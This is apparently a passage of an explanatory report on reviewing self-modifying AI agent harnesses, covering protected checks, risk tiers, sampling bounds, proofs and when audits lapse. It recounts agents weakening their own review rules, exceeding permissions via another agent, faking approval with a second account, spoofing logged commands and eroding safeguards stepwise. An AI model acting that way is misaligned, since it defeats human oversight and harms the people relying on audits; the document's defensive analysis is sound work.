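- Flag any change that reduces testing.
+ Flag any change that reduces testing without giving a reason.
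```

The agent attaches a reason to every change it makes, so the new rule would never flag anything. It would still look like a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, which the reviewer produces in large numbers. All later changes would go through the weaker check.

The reviewer can also change without any edit to its own files. Newman and colleagues found that 55% of respondents had used or seen others use team-specific instructions to make AI reviews more accurate, and some teams give the same instructions to the agents that write the code. If the shop's reviewer reads the team's rules from the agent's prompt file, the edit to the testing instruction changes those rules. A fix that skips most of the tests then follows the rules, so the reviewer has no basis for flagging it. Stored "learnings" like CodeRabbit's could change the reviewer's rules in the same way, without a diff.

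A detection rate measured on single attempts is also too optimistic for a self-modification loop that can try again. Suppose the reviewer catches a harmful edit 84.2% of the time and the agent submits five different versions of it. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.842⁵, or 58%. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that understands the problem will recognise it in every version. Over many rounds, a loop that keeps whatever the reviewer approves will favour edits that the reviewer fails to question, whether or not the agent is trying to evade review.

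The simplest protection is to have the old reviewer, with its old instructions, judge any change that affects the reviewer, and to keep the old reviewer and its instructions where the agent can't write to them. The team can then test the new version on a fixed set of planted faults and correct edits that the agent has never seen. This is much easier than testing people, who need weeks to get through 20 planted faults. At the price Wang and colleagues paid for Opus 5, about nine cents per sample, 200 planted faults would cost around $19. If the reviewer caught 168 of them, or 84%, the 95% confidence interval would run from 78% to 88%. That is narrow enough to reveal a serious drop before the new reviewer approves anything.

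## Choosing what the agent may change and what a person must read

The shop's agent could also weaken the tests, logs, permission settings and merge rules by editing them, so they need the same protection as the automated reviewer. Once the agent can't write to any of these checks, its remaining edits can do less damage, and people can spend their time on the few that could still do a lot. The shop has to be selective, because its five reviewers have 7.5 hours a day for changes that take 12.5 hours to read.

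### Parts that the agent cannot write to

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, built a self-modification loop in which an agent may rewrite any file in its harness or add new ones. A model with frozen weights starts with a 49-line harness and attempts 60 tasks. It then reads the full records of those runs, including its scores, and edits the harness it is running on. No person approves the edits, so all the protection comes from parts of the system that the agent can't change.

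| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed kernel calls the model, runs commands and records each run | Edits to the records | False claims in the agent's own notes |
| The loop accepts edits in one folder only | Edits to the graders and the acceptance check | Harmful edits inside the folder |
| Each new version must complete a run with a mock model, or the old one stays | Versions that crash | Versions that run but do worse |
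| A cap limits how many lines the agent may add | Large rewrites | Deletions and notes, which don't count |
| The agent edits in a sandbox with access to only a few websites | Looking up answers online | Anything that needs no network |
| Answers and grading tests arrive after the agent has finished | Copying the answers | Guessing what the grader rewards |

In the evaluations, a script also scanned the records for signs of cheating and other agents checked whatever it flagged. They confirmed no cases.

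These safeguards protect the checks, but they don't ensure that the edits are good. One of the four models, GPT-5.6 Luna, added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets too long. Over the next three rounds, Luna cut the history this code keeps from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks that involved talking to a user, the code also deleted the user's requests, and the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Every version passed the checks because it ran, but Luna's final harness scored 9.23 points below the 49-line harness it started with. Xu therefore recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and also reviewing the agent's code before anyone uses it.

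Putting a rule where the agent can't edit it can make a bad edit nearly harmless. Xu's starting prompt includes a rule against ever cheating, but the agent can edit that prompt, so the outer program repeats the rule at the end of every task description. The shop could similarly have its merge system run the full test suite on every bug fix. Then, if the agent edits itself to run fewer tests, it only learns later that a fix has broken another file.

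Protecting a file also means checking which other agents can write to it. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent that investigates incidents at the company. Its account can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. After a model upgrade, it messaged a Claude agent that could write code over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, concludes that a boundary has to limit access and actions, because neither a model's instructions nor its presumed abilities provide protection. The shop should therefore list the agents that can write to each protected file and the agents that can send them requests.

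### Sorting the rest by what a bad edit could do

The agent has to be allowed to edit some parts that affect safety, because an agent that can't change its prompt or tools has little left to improve. The team can sort these parts by the worst damage a bad edit could plausibly do and by whether anyone could undo that damage.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out a scheme of this kind for regulated industries. For strategic decisions, a person must approve the approach before the agent writes any code, then review the evidence before deployment. A middle tier covers changes with a direct effect, as well as changes with an indirect effect that involve personal data or can't be reversed. The agent writes and tests these changes alone, but a person approves the deployment. Low-impact changes go through automatically, with monitoring afterwards.

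A version for the shop's harness might look like this:

| Tier | Parts | What happens to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Grader and sample bugs, logs, permissions, merge rules, the automated reviewer and its prompt | The agent can only request it, and a person decides and makes the change |
| Read | Prompts, lasting notes, the step limit, tools that reach the network, code that decides what the agent sees | A person reads it before it takes effect |
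| Sampled | Other tool code | Tests and the automated reviewer decide, and people later read a random share |
| Mechanical | Renames and formatting | A script repeats the edit and compares the results |

Because of Luna's failure, the second tier includes code that decides what the agent sees. Shortening a long history looks like routine maintenance, so a team that sorted edits by appearance would probably have reviewed only a sample of such changes.

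A person needs to read prompt edits even when an automated reviewer has checked them first. Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to agents' instruction files, and tested whether AI reviewers would raise them too. The strongest agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of them. The agents' other comments may still have been useful, but these rates are far too low for a team to let a model approve prompt edits alone.

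The merge system should enforce the tiers, because people don't reliably look harder at riskier changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests that change both a program and the systems that deploy it. When people wrote the changes, those that touched infrastructure got an outside review about as often as those that didn't (73.4% compared with 72.2%). For agents' changes, the effect of touching infrastructure was inconsistent. Among contributors without special rights in a project, 82.7% of people's changes got an outside review, but only 63.6% of agents' changes did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, only half said they require additional human review for high-risk changes.

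When a pull request contains edits from several tiers, reviewers should apply the highest tier's rules to the whole request. Otherwise the agent's edit to its testing instruction could pass unnoticed inside a long, dull change to a tool. The agent must also have no say in which tier a change belongs to.

### Limits on size, a stated purpose and a way back

Xu capped the number of new lines at 500 in the first round and lowered the cap to 441, 300, 159 and finally 100. In early runs without a cap, the agent had collected rules that suited only individual tasks and was still making large edits in the last rounds. A cap also makes the reading time predictable. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need at most 7.5 hours to read the 1,500 lines that the five rounds could add, and at most half an hour for the last round. The shop should also count deleted lines and set a daily total so that the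 agent can't avoid the cap by splitting a large edit.

Without a limit on length, a change can become too long for anyone to review. Osmani (2026) recalls in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-written pull request of 13,000 lines partly because nobody had time to review it.

Osmani also recommends that each pull request state its purpose in a sentence or two, give evidence that it works, name its risk tier and the parts that AI wrote, and point to one or two areas that need human attention. For a harness change, the purpose is the most useful of these. If the stated purpose is "fix the login bug", the reviewer can ask why the diff contains a new testing instruction. Adding a predicted effect also helps. Xu's agent keeps notes on whether its earlier edits did what it expected, and the shop could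 require the same. If an edit is predicted to halve the time per bug, someone can check after 50 jobs and withdraw it if nothing has changed.

Withdrawing an edit has to be quick and complete. Xu treats the code and the notes as one version, so keeping the old version means keeping both. If the shop restored only the code, its agent would keep following whatever the bad version had written in the notes file. Even a complete restore can't undo what the agent did in the meantime. An edit that could lead the agent to delete customer records therefore belongs in the tier that a person reads, even if the edit itself is easy to reverse.

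Under these rules, the shop's reviewers spend five hours on the ten prompt and permission edits, at half an hour each, and a script handles the four renames. If the reviewers stay at 80% of their capacity, they have one hour left, enough for four of the 26 ordinary changes. They should pick these at random after approval, so that nothing about a change reveals beforehand whether a person will read it.

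### How Anthropic divides the work

Clinton's account, published in August 2026, describes a similar approach at a large company, Anthropic. More than half of the code merged there now goes in through an internal version of its agent Claude Tag, while engineers direct the work and have final approval. The company sorts its code by risk, requiring strict human approval for some entire codebases and allowing automated reviewers to approve changes elsewhere.

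When someone opens a pull request, several agents review it. Each has one narrow task and access to information about past incidents. Conventional code scanners post their findings next to the agents' comments. Tests check fixed rules, such as that one user can never read another's data, and can trigger further manual review. The company logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

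A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode. It posts comments for people to approve until they trust it, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. This is a sensible way to introduce a reviewer, because people lose some reading time to its early mistakes, but it can't approve anything yet.

The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton attributes the increase to growing confidence in the findings since the company began requiring agents to prove each one is valid. Anthropic judged that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

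Both results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The rise in comments could mean that reviewers find more faults, or that they comment on points that people used to let pass. The estimate of one third comes from looking back at known bugs, and it implies that about two thirds would still have been missed. But these bugs had already escaped the earlier process, so the share of all bugs caught could well be higher.

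Clinton doesn't disclose any reviewer's detection rate or false alarm rate, or how many faults the process has missed. The account also omits the sampling rate, the share of changes that agents approve without a person, the results of the planted malicious changes, and the standard a reviewer must meet to leave its trial. Clinton says the narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, which is doubtful if they all run on similar models, since models tend to miss the same faults.

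The process includes changing the harness. When an agent discovers a new kind of bug, the company updates the instruction files its coding agents read so that later code avoids that kind of bug. Clinton doesn't say whether a person approves these updates.

The article also cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. This is evidence that automatic approval need not lead to more failures, but Intercom presumably chose its safest changes for automatic approval, and other improvements may explain the drop.

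### What a clean sample proves

The missing sampling rate matters because a small sample can look very reassuring and prove little. Suppose the shop has approved 5,000 changes without human review. Reviewers later read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. Let f be the share of approvals that contain a fault and d the reviewers' detection rate. Each change they read has a chance of f × d of revealing a fault, so the chance that n changes reveal none is

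(1 − f × d)^n.

If f were high, a clean sample would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

3 / (n × d).

A sample of 300 changes with a detection rate of 50% can't rule out a fault rate of 2%, so the 5,000 approvals could contain anywhere from zero to 100 faults.

| Changes read, none found faulty | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 80% |
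|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (750 faults) | 6% (300) | 3.8% (188) |
| 300 | 5% (250) | 2% (100) | 1.3% (63) |
| 1,000 | 1.5% (75) | 0.6% (30) | 0.4% (19) |

The shop has to measure the detection rate with planted faults. When its reviewers caught eight out of 20, their true rate could have been as low as 22%, which would raise the bound for 300 changes to 4.5%. If the reviewers find real faults, the 3 in the formula must be replaced with a larger number. For two faults it is 6.3, so finding two in 300 changes at a 50% detection rate gives a best estimate of 1.3% and an upper bound of 4.2%. The shop should then search the other approved changes for similar faults and consider moving that kind of change up a tier.

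Random samples work well for finding common faults. If 5% of approvals were faulty, reviewers with a 50% detection rate would find seven or eight faults in a sample of 300, and would have only about one chance in 2,000 of finding none. But if just one of the 5,000 edits were disastrous, the sample would have a 6% chance of including it and the reviewers a 3% chance of catching it, and by then it would already have taken effect. Sampling can therefore show whether the automatic approvals are generally sound, but edits that could do severe damage need a human reader before they take effect.

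A sample weighted by risk, like Anthropic's, includes more of the dangerous changes, but the team has to choose at random within each tier and calculate a separate bound for each. If the shop read four changes a day, it would read about 770 of its next 5,000 ordinary changes, enough for a bound of 0.8%.

### What tests and proofs can replace

Automated tests can answer some questions without a human reader. Before each merge, one protected test can check that the new version is refused when it tries to write to the payments folder, and another can check that the score summary covers all 200 sample bugs. A machine-checked proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, not just the cases a test tries, and with AI such proofs now take far less work to produce.

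Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI should prove its code correct so that people don't have to review it. Mistakes in the proof don't matter, because a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a collaboration with the startup Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned 239 of these tests, from 123 open-source libraries, into statements about the compiled programs and proved that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's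 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A person has to read the specification, which states what was proved, and the proof's assumptions, but doesn't have to read those 180 million lines. These proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so they don't cover faults that arise between threads or from unusual hardware behaviour. They also don't rule out logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

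A project that used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, has similar limits. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), its proofs show that the kernel doesn't crash, but not that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't leak data to another. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that the proofs rely on.

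A proof can remain valid after a settings change removes the protection it was meant to provide. Suppose Claude proves that the shop's agent can write only to the folders listed in its settings. Someone then approves the agent's request to widen that list to the whole "shop" folder, which includes the payments code. The proof still holds, but the agent can now edit payments. A specification that the agent can never write to the payments folder would have blocked the change.

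Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe two ways a valid proof can mislead. The proof may be about a model of the program that differs from the real code. When researchers asked AI models to write formal descriptions of real systems, the results scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. The statement it proves may also not say what its author meant. In one example, an AI translator was given the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so nothing can make the statement false, and a checker will accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for expert specifications, but these examples come from other groups' research.

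Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the properties proved and the parts trusted. The same practice suits a harness. Permission checks, step limits and the code that saves scores follow exact rules that a short specification can state. But no specification can define whether a prompt gives the agent good advice, so proofs can't replace human review of prompts.

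### Reading everything or reading no code

Some engineers would object that a person should read every change. Osmani quotes Greg Foster of Graphite, a company that makes review tools, who sees a huge risk in shipping code that no person has read or understood. If something breaks, the engineer on call has to understand the code to repair it. Sorting changes into tiers can also go wrong, and a person who reads everything may notice that two harmless-looking edits conflict.

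*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that reading every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", and favours matching the review to the risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of the 202 developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. Reviewers who must read everything in too little time also tend to skim it all, including the permission changes.

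However, many harness edits bring little benefit, so a team can sometimes cap output by slowing its agents down without losing much. One loop with Xu's limits would need at most 7.5 hours of reading over five rounds, and a team running it should read every change. Tiers become necessary when a team has good reason to want more changes than its reviewers can read carefully.

In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) takes the opposite position and reads no code. The engineer writes the requirements, has agents build and test the software, sends each change through reviewers built on different models, and then tries the result as a user would. Martin admits that stopping human review isn't safe, that some bugs will ship, and that teams lose a way of learning their own codebase. But in Martin's experience, most human review was about style and egos, and extra passes by a model are now very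 cheap.

This could work for an app whose faults show up in use and are easy to repair, but a harness is a poor candidate. Trying out the shop's agent on a few bugs wouldn't reveal that it has stopped running most of its tests, because the fixes would usually still work. Martin also refuses to hand over the requirements, since different models can all produce the same wrong result when the specification is wrong. A harness's prompt contains many of its requirements, so Martin's rule would require a person to read the agent's two-line edit to its testing instruction.

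## When an earlier audit stops applying

A team can sort its harness changes well and read the dangerous ones carefully, yet still not know whether its last audit describes the agent it runs today. Reviewers look at one diff at a time, and each merged change makes the agent a little less like the one the auditors examined.

In the shop's March audit, the agent fixed 200 sample bugs without breaking the checkout page. That result applies only to the model and harness tested, with the permissions and systems the shop had then. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that breaks the page in 1.5% of fixes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

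Changing only the harness can alter an agent's behaviour as well as its benchmark scores. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary OpenAI experiments in which models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could be over 100 times lower in a production harness than in OpenAI's research setup. That is one developer's result on one evaluation, but it suggests that an audit of a product may reveal little about the same model in a barer harness.

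The environment can also change even if the team changes nothing. In a "rug-pull" attack, an outside tool changes after the team has vetted it, and the agent keeps trusting it.

### Which changes undo which conclusions

An audit supports conclusions about what an agent can do, how it tends to behave, and which safeguards hold. A harness change may invalidate one of these conclusions but not the others, so the team needs to know which kind it is relying on.

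| Change | What the agent can do | How it tends to behave | Which safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Test again | Test again | Test any that a more able agent might get around |
| New tool or higher step limit | Claims that it can't do something lapse | Test again on jobs that use the tool | Check the limits on the tool |
| Prompt edit or lasting note | Test again if the edit affects how it works | Test again | Rules in code stand, but rules in the prompt may not |
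| Wider permission | Claims about what it can reach lapse | Test again where it has new options | Test again |
| Looser test or grader | New scores aren't comparable with old ones | The same | Any safeguard that relies on the test lapses |
| Rename that a script has verified | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Claims that an agent can't do something are especially easy to invalidate, because any improvement to the agent might make them false. Self-modification loops have doubled some models' benchmark scores without changing the weights. Claims about a permission check in code are easier to keep valid. If neither the check nor its settings have changed, even many prompt edits shouldn't affect it, and one automated test can confirm that it still works.

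Audit findings about behaviour are the hardest to carry over from one version to the next. The shop agent's edit to its testing instruction doesn't change its abilities or permissions, but it does remove a habit that the March result depended on.

### A loosened test, a new permission and a disabled approval

Gertler and colleagues describe three edits that might not alarm any reviewer. An agent first changes a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally removes the requirement that a person approve the tool's actions beforehand.

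In the shop, the agent might justify the looser test by saying that the old one kept failing for trivial reasons. After that change, its success rate can't be compared with the one from March. The write permission could be for a tool that updates product descriptions, but it also lets the agent alter the live site, so any earlier claim that it can't is no longer true. By the time the agent proposes to drop the approval, staff have clicked "yes" several hundred times and are glad to be rid of it. The agent can then publish unfinished work without a test rejecting it or a person seeing it first.

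Gertler and colleagues call this pattern progressive envelope degradation. Each diff shows one small change from the previous version, so a reviewer has to remember the earlier changes to see the loss. A diff between the current harness and the audited one would show all three edits together. For a large harness, that diff may be too long to read, but a list of the tests, permissions and approvals in March and now should fit on a page or two.

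### Edits that pass one by one and fail together

The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that improves agents' harnesses and rejects any edit that makes an agent fail a task it had previously solved.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. For five rounds in a row, the system added another reminder rule to the harness. The agent's compliance score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. The component that vets edits flagged that all five were of the same kind, but it approved a sixth, and compliance fell to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system had replaced the reminders with a different kind of edit.

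No single edit had broken the rule, because the rule was too coarse to notice what was happening. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and the task counts as solved if either succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance that the task counts as solved is

1 − (1 − p)².

When p falls from 95% to 70%, this falls only from 99.8% to 91%. An edit can therefore make the agent much less reliable on many tasks and still have a good chance of passing.

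The same weakness did more damage on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the score peaked at 73.8% (76 of 103 tasks) in round four and fell to 49.5% (51 tasks) after 15 rounds. It fell by an average of a little over two points a round, while chance alone could move a single score by 8.5 points either way. Comparing each version with the previous one would probably never have flagged the decline, but comparing it with round four would have.

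Keeping several versions of the harness and sending each task to the one that suits it let the GAIA score reach 87.4% without falling back afterward. But it also makes more work for auditors, because they can't infer much about a task handled by one version from an audit of another.

These figures measure task success, and *HarnessX* scored the agents on the same tasks it used to improve them. The figures don't show that safety declines in the same way. But the rule failed to protect the scores it was designed for, so there is little reason to expect it to protect safety, which nobody was measuring.

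In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at safety in agents whose model, memory, tools or workflow changed over time. Although nobody had attacked the agents or edited their safety rules, some became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they collected memories of past tasks, and some built or reused tools with security holes. One customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds earn good ratings and became too ready to give them.

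### Does a small edit leave the audit standing?

Many harness edits change very little, which should help an earlier audit stay valid. In a HarnessX experiment on simulated household tasks, four rounds of mostly prompt edits gained less than 1% each. By the fourth round, none of the improvements the system predicted for particular tasks occurred. Shah and Kathrotia cite long-term studies of human-maintained harnesses in which tuning often stalls. They also find that systems that rewrite the whole harness tend to overfit, so their gains don't carry over to other tasks.

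This is a good argument against assuming that every merged edit invalidates an earlier audit, but a small effect on a benchmark doesn't imply a small effect on the property the auditors tested. The shop agent's edit to its testing instruction might leave its bug-fixing score unchanged while doubling the number of broken pages. The studies that Shah and Kathrotia cite also found that new releases often did worse on earlier tasks, and an audit result can stop being true in the same way.

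### The odds after 100 changes

If each change has a probability p of undoing an audited property, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n changes has done so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 0.5% per change, 100 changes give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Chance per change | After 40 changes | After 100 | After 200 | Changes until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 105 |
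| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 21 |
| 2% | 55% | 87% | 98% | 5 |

The 0.5% is an assumption, and the shop would need a lot of data to replace it with a measured rate. If it reran the audit's tests after each of 100 changes and saw no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The result can be too high because it assumes that changes are independent. One agent writes most of the shop's changes, so they share its habits. Suppose 5% of agents have a bad habit that spoils one change in ten, and the rest have none. The average is still 0.5% per change, but the chance of at least one bad change in 100 is now about 5%. An agent with the habit will produce around ten bad changes in 100, however, so a team that finds one should look for others.

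Interactions between changes have the opposite effect, as the telecoms experiment suggests. A set of 100 changes contains 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would again be about 39%, and a reviewer who judged each change alone might find none of them. With 200 changes, the number of pairs rises to 19,900 and the chance to 86%, compared with 63% in the table. The risk from interactions grows faster than the number of changes, so waiting twice as long between audits could more than double it.

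### A safety argument that counts on code review

AI companies' own safety reports can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work, and rates it as very low but not negligible. One safeguard is a rule that a person must review code before it enters the shared codebases. A Claude model also comments on the code but can't block it.

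Pull-request review matters most to the argument about targeted sabotage of safety research, where the model would have to introduce a few well-chosen faults without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers review and its other monitoring a moderate safeguard against this, and says no single measure gives strong assurance. The argument also rests on evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals and isn't skilled enough to hide what it does.

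According to the description of these safeguards, an automated monitor of coding sessions caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in testing, but the description gives no detection rate for the people who review pull requests. Anthropic says human review seems weak against even simple disguises in a related task, approving an agent's commands.

The report describes serious harm as "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, so such a change would undermine the report. In February, humans frequently took part in and reviewed every critical part of the research work that Claude did, but Anthropic expected that to change.

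METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, reviewed a separate version of the sabotage argument. It agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognises a test. It also said it would be less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A new model has no such record on its first day, even if every safeguard stays the same.

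METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI speeds up research too much. METR also notes that the report and the review cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a later and much stronger model.

Anthropic wrote a new assessment for that model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days later, it issued a correction explaining that attack tests had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have thought the audit was broader than it was.

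### What had changed by August

Anthropic's next full report covers events up to 15 July. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Code review had apparently changed too. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the August report describes pull-request review as based on Claude Opus 4.8, and infers that people no longer do most of it. Clinton's account from the same month also describes automated reviewers approving changes in some codebases. If that inference is right, a safeguard that the February argument called mandatory no longer covered all the code it once did.

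Monitoring had improved in some respects, with staff reading about 50 suspicious sessions a week, up from about 20 in February. But it still missed some employees and some work on clusters with very sensitive resources. In one case that Zvi recounts, an unmonitored employee gave an agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. Because of old instructions, the agents it started ran without permission checks or monitoring, safeguards that a reader of the report might have assumed were on. Staff noticed when one of these agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

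The effect of such gaps on the safety argument can be large. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the August report expects a misaligned model to make several attempts at harm, some of them where a monitor can see, so that Anthropic catches at least one and responds. Let c be the share of activity that the monitor covers, d its detection rate and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

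1 − (1 − c × d)^k.

If a monitor covers 25% of an agent's work and detects 90% of the attempts it sees, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If a harness change moves work elsewhere and cuts coverage to 5%, that chance falls to 37%, even though the detection rate is the same. If the agent works only on an unmonitored cluster, the chance is zero.

An approval in the log may not be reliable evidence either. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times, and in ten runs the agent attacked real targets on the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, describes the worst case, in which the agent opened a pull request that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the model,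 Claude Mythos 5, was running without its usual cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. Still, a rule that someone other than the author must approve a change works only if the merge system can verify that the second account belongs to a person.

An audit can also be wrong from the start. The February report overlooked the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Anthropic later found that conversations there had run without filters for biological weapons, and Zvi traces this to a flag that marked the traffic as internal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company therefore raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. A new audit should therefore list every place where the agent runs, not just update the old list.

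### How regulators treat changes after approval

Regulators have a similar problem with products that change after approval. European and American law let a company declare some changes in advance.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Gertler and colleagues point out that it provides no common way to record a harness that changes separately from its model.

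The US Food and Drug Administration allows medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Most coding agents, including the shop's, probably fall outside both rules. The American plan is the more useful model for harness changes because it ties permission for a change to tests and pass marks that the maker sets beforehand. The European definition depends mainly on the effect of an unplanned change, which is hard for a team to judge across forty small edits. A self-modifying agent doesn't fit either scheme neatly because nobody knows what it will write next, but its owners can still specify which files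 it may edit, how much it may change them, and what each new version must pass.

### When to audit again

A team first needs an exact record of what it audited. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording what ships in a release, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. The record of each change should give the old and new values, who asked for it and who authorised it. The shop should also save the model version and the agent's notes, and keep the March version runnable so that it can be tested alongside the current one.

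The agent shouldn't be able to write to this record, and someone should compare it with the settings in force. An agent that can disable an approval might also leave that change out of the log. In OpenAI's July incident, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. An independent investigation found small-scale spoofing of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Someone should also check the test environment. Zvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation before a review revealed it.

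The team should then write down what would reopen each conclusion, while the auditors still remember what they relied on. Anthropic's first sabotage report, a 2025 pilot, set out which future models it would still cover, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the shop, a new model, a wider permission, a removed approval, a looser test or a gap in the logs should trigger new tests before the change takes effect. An incident that the audit implied was very unlikely should also trigger new tests.

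Some triggers require only a partial audit. A wider permission calls for new access tests, while an edit to the testing instruction calls for rerunning the checkout test. The rerun needs about as many bugs as the original. If the agent fixed 50 bugs without breaking the page, the shop could rule out only failure rates above about 6%, compared with 1.5% for 200 bugs. The bugs should also be new, because the agent may have kept notes on the old ones.

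Testing only what a change seems to affect will miss conflicts that nobody expected, so the team also needs a full audit after a set number of changes. If it accepts a 10% chance that an audit conclusion no longer holds, and assumes each change has a 0.5% chance of invalidating that conclusion, it should repeat the audit every 21 changes. That was manageable when the team merged forty changes in three months, but at forty a day it would need a new audit about twice a day.

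A busy shop could audit releases instead. The agents' changes, including lasting notes, would collect in a test version for a week while customers kept using the audited one. The shop would then freeze the test version, run the full set of audit tests on all the changes together, and release it only if it passed. It should compare the results with the March version's as well as last week's, because a loss of half a point a week is easy to miss until it adds up to ten points. If a full audit takes longer than a week, the shop has to release less often or automate more of the tests.

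Even an unchanged harness needs periodic audits, because outside tools, the shop's own software and attackers' methods all change. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, and a small team could reasonably start with the same interval.
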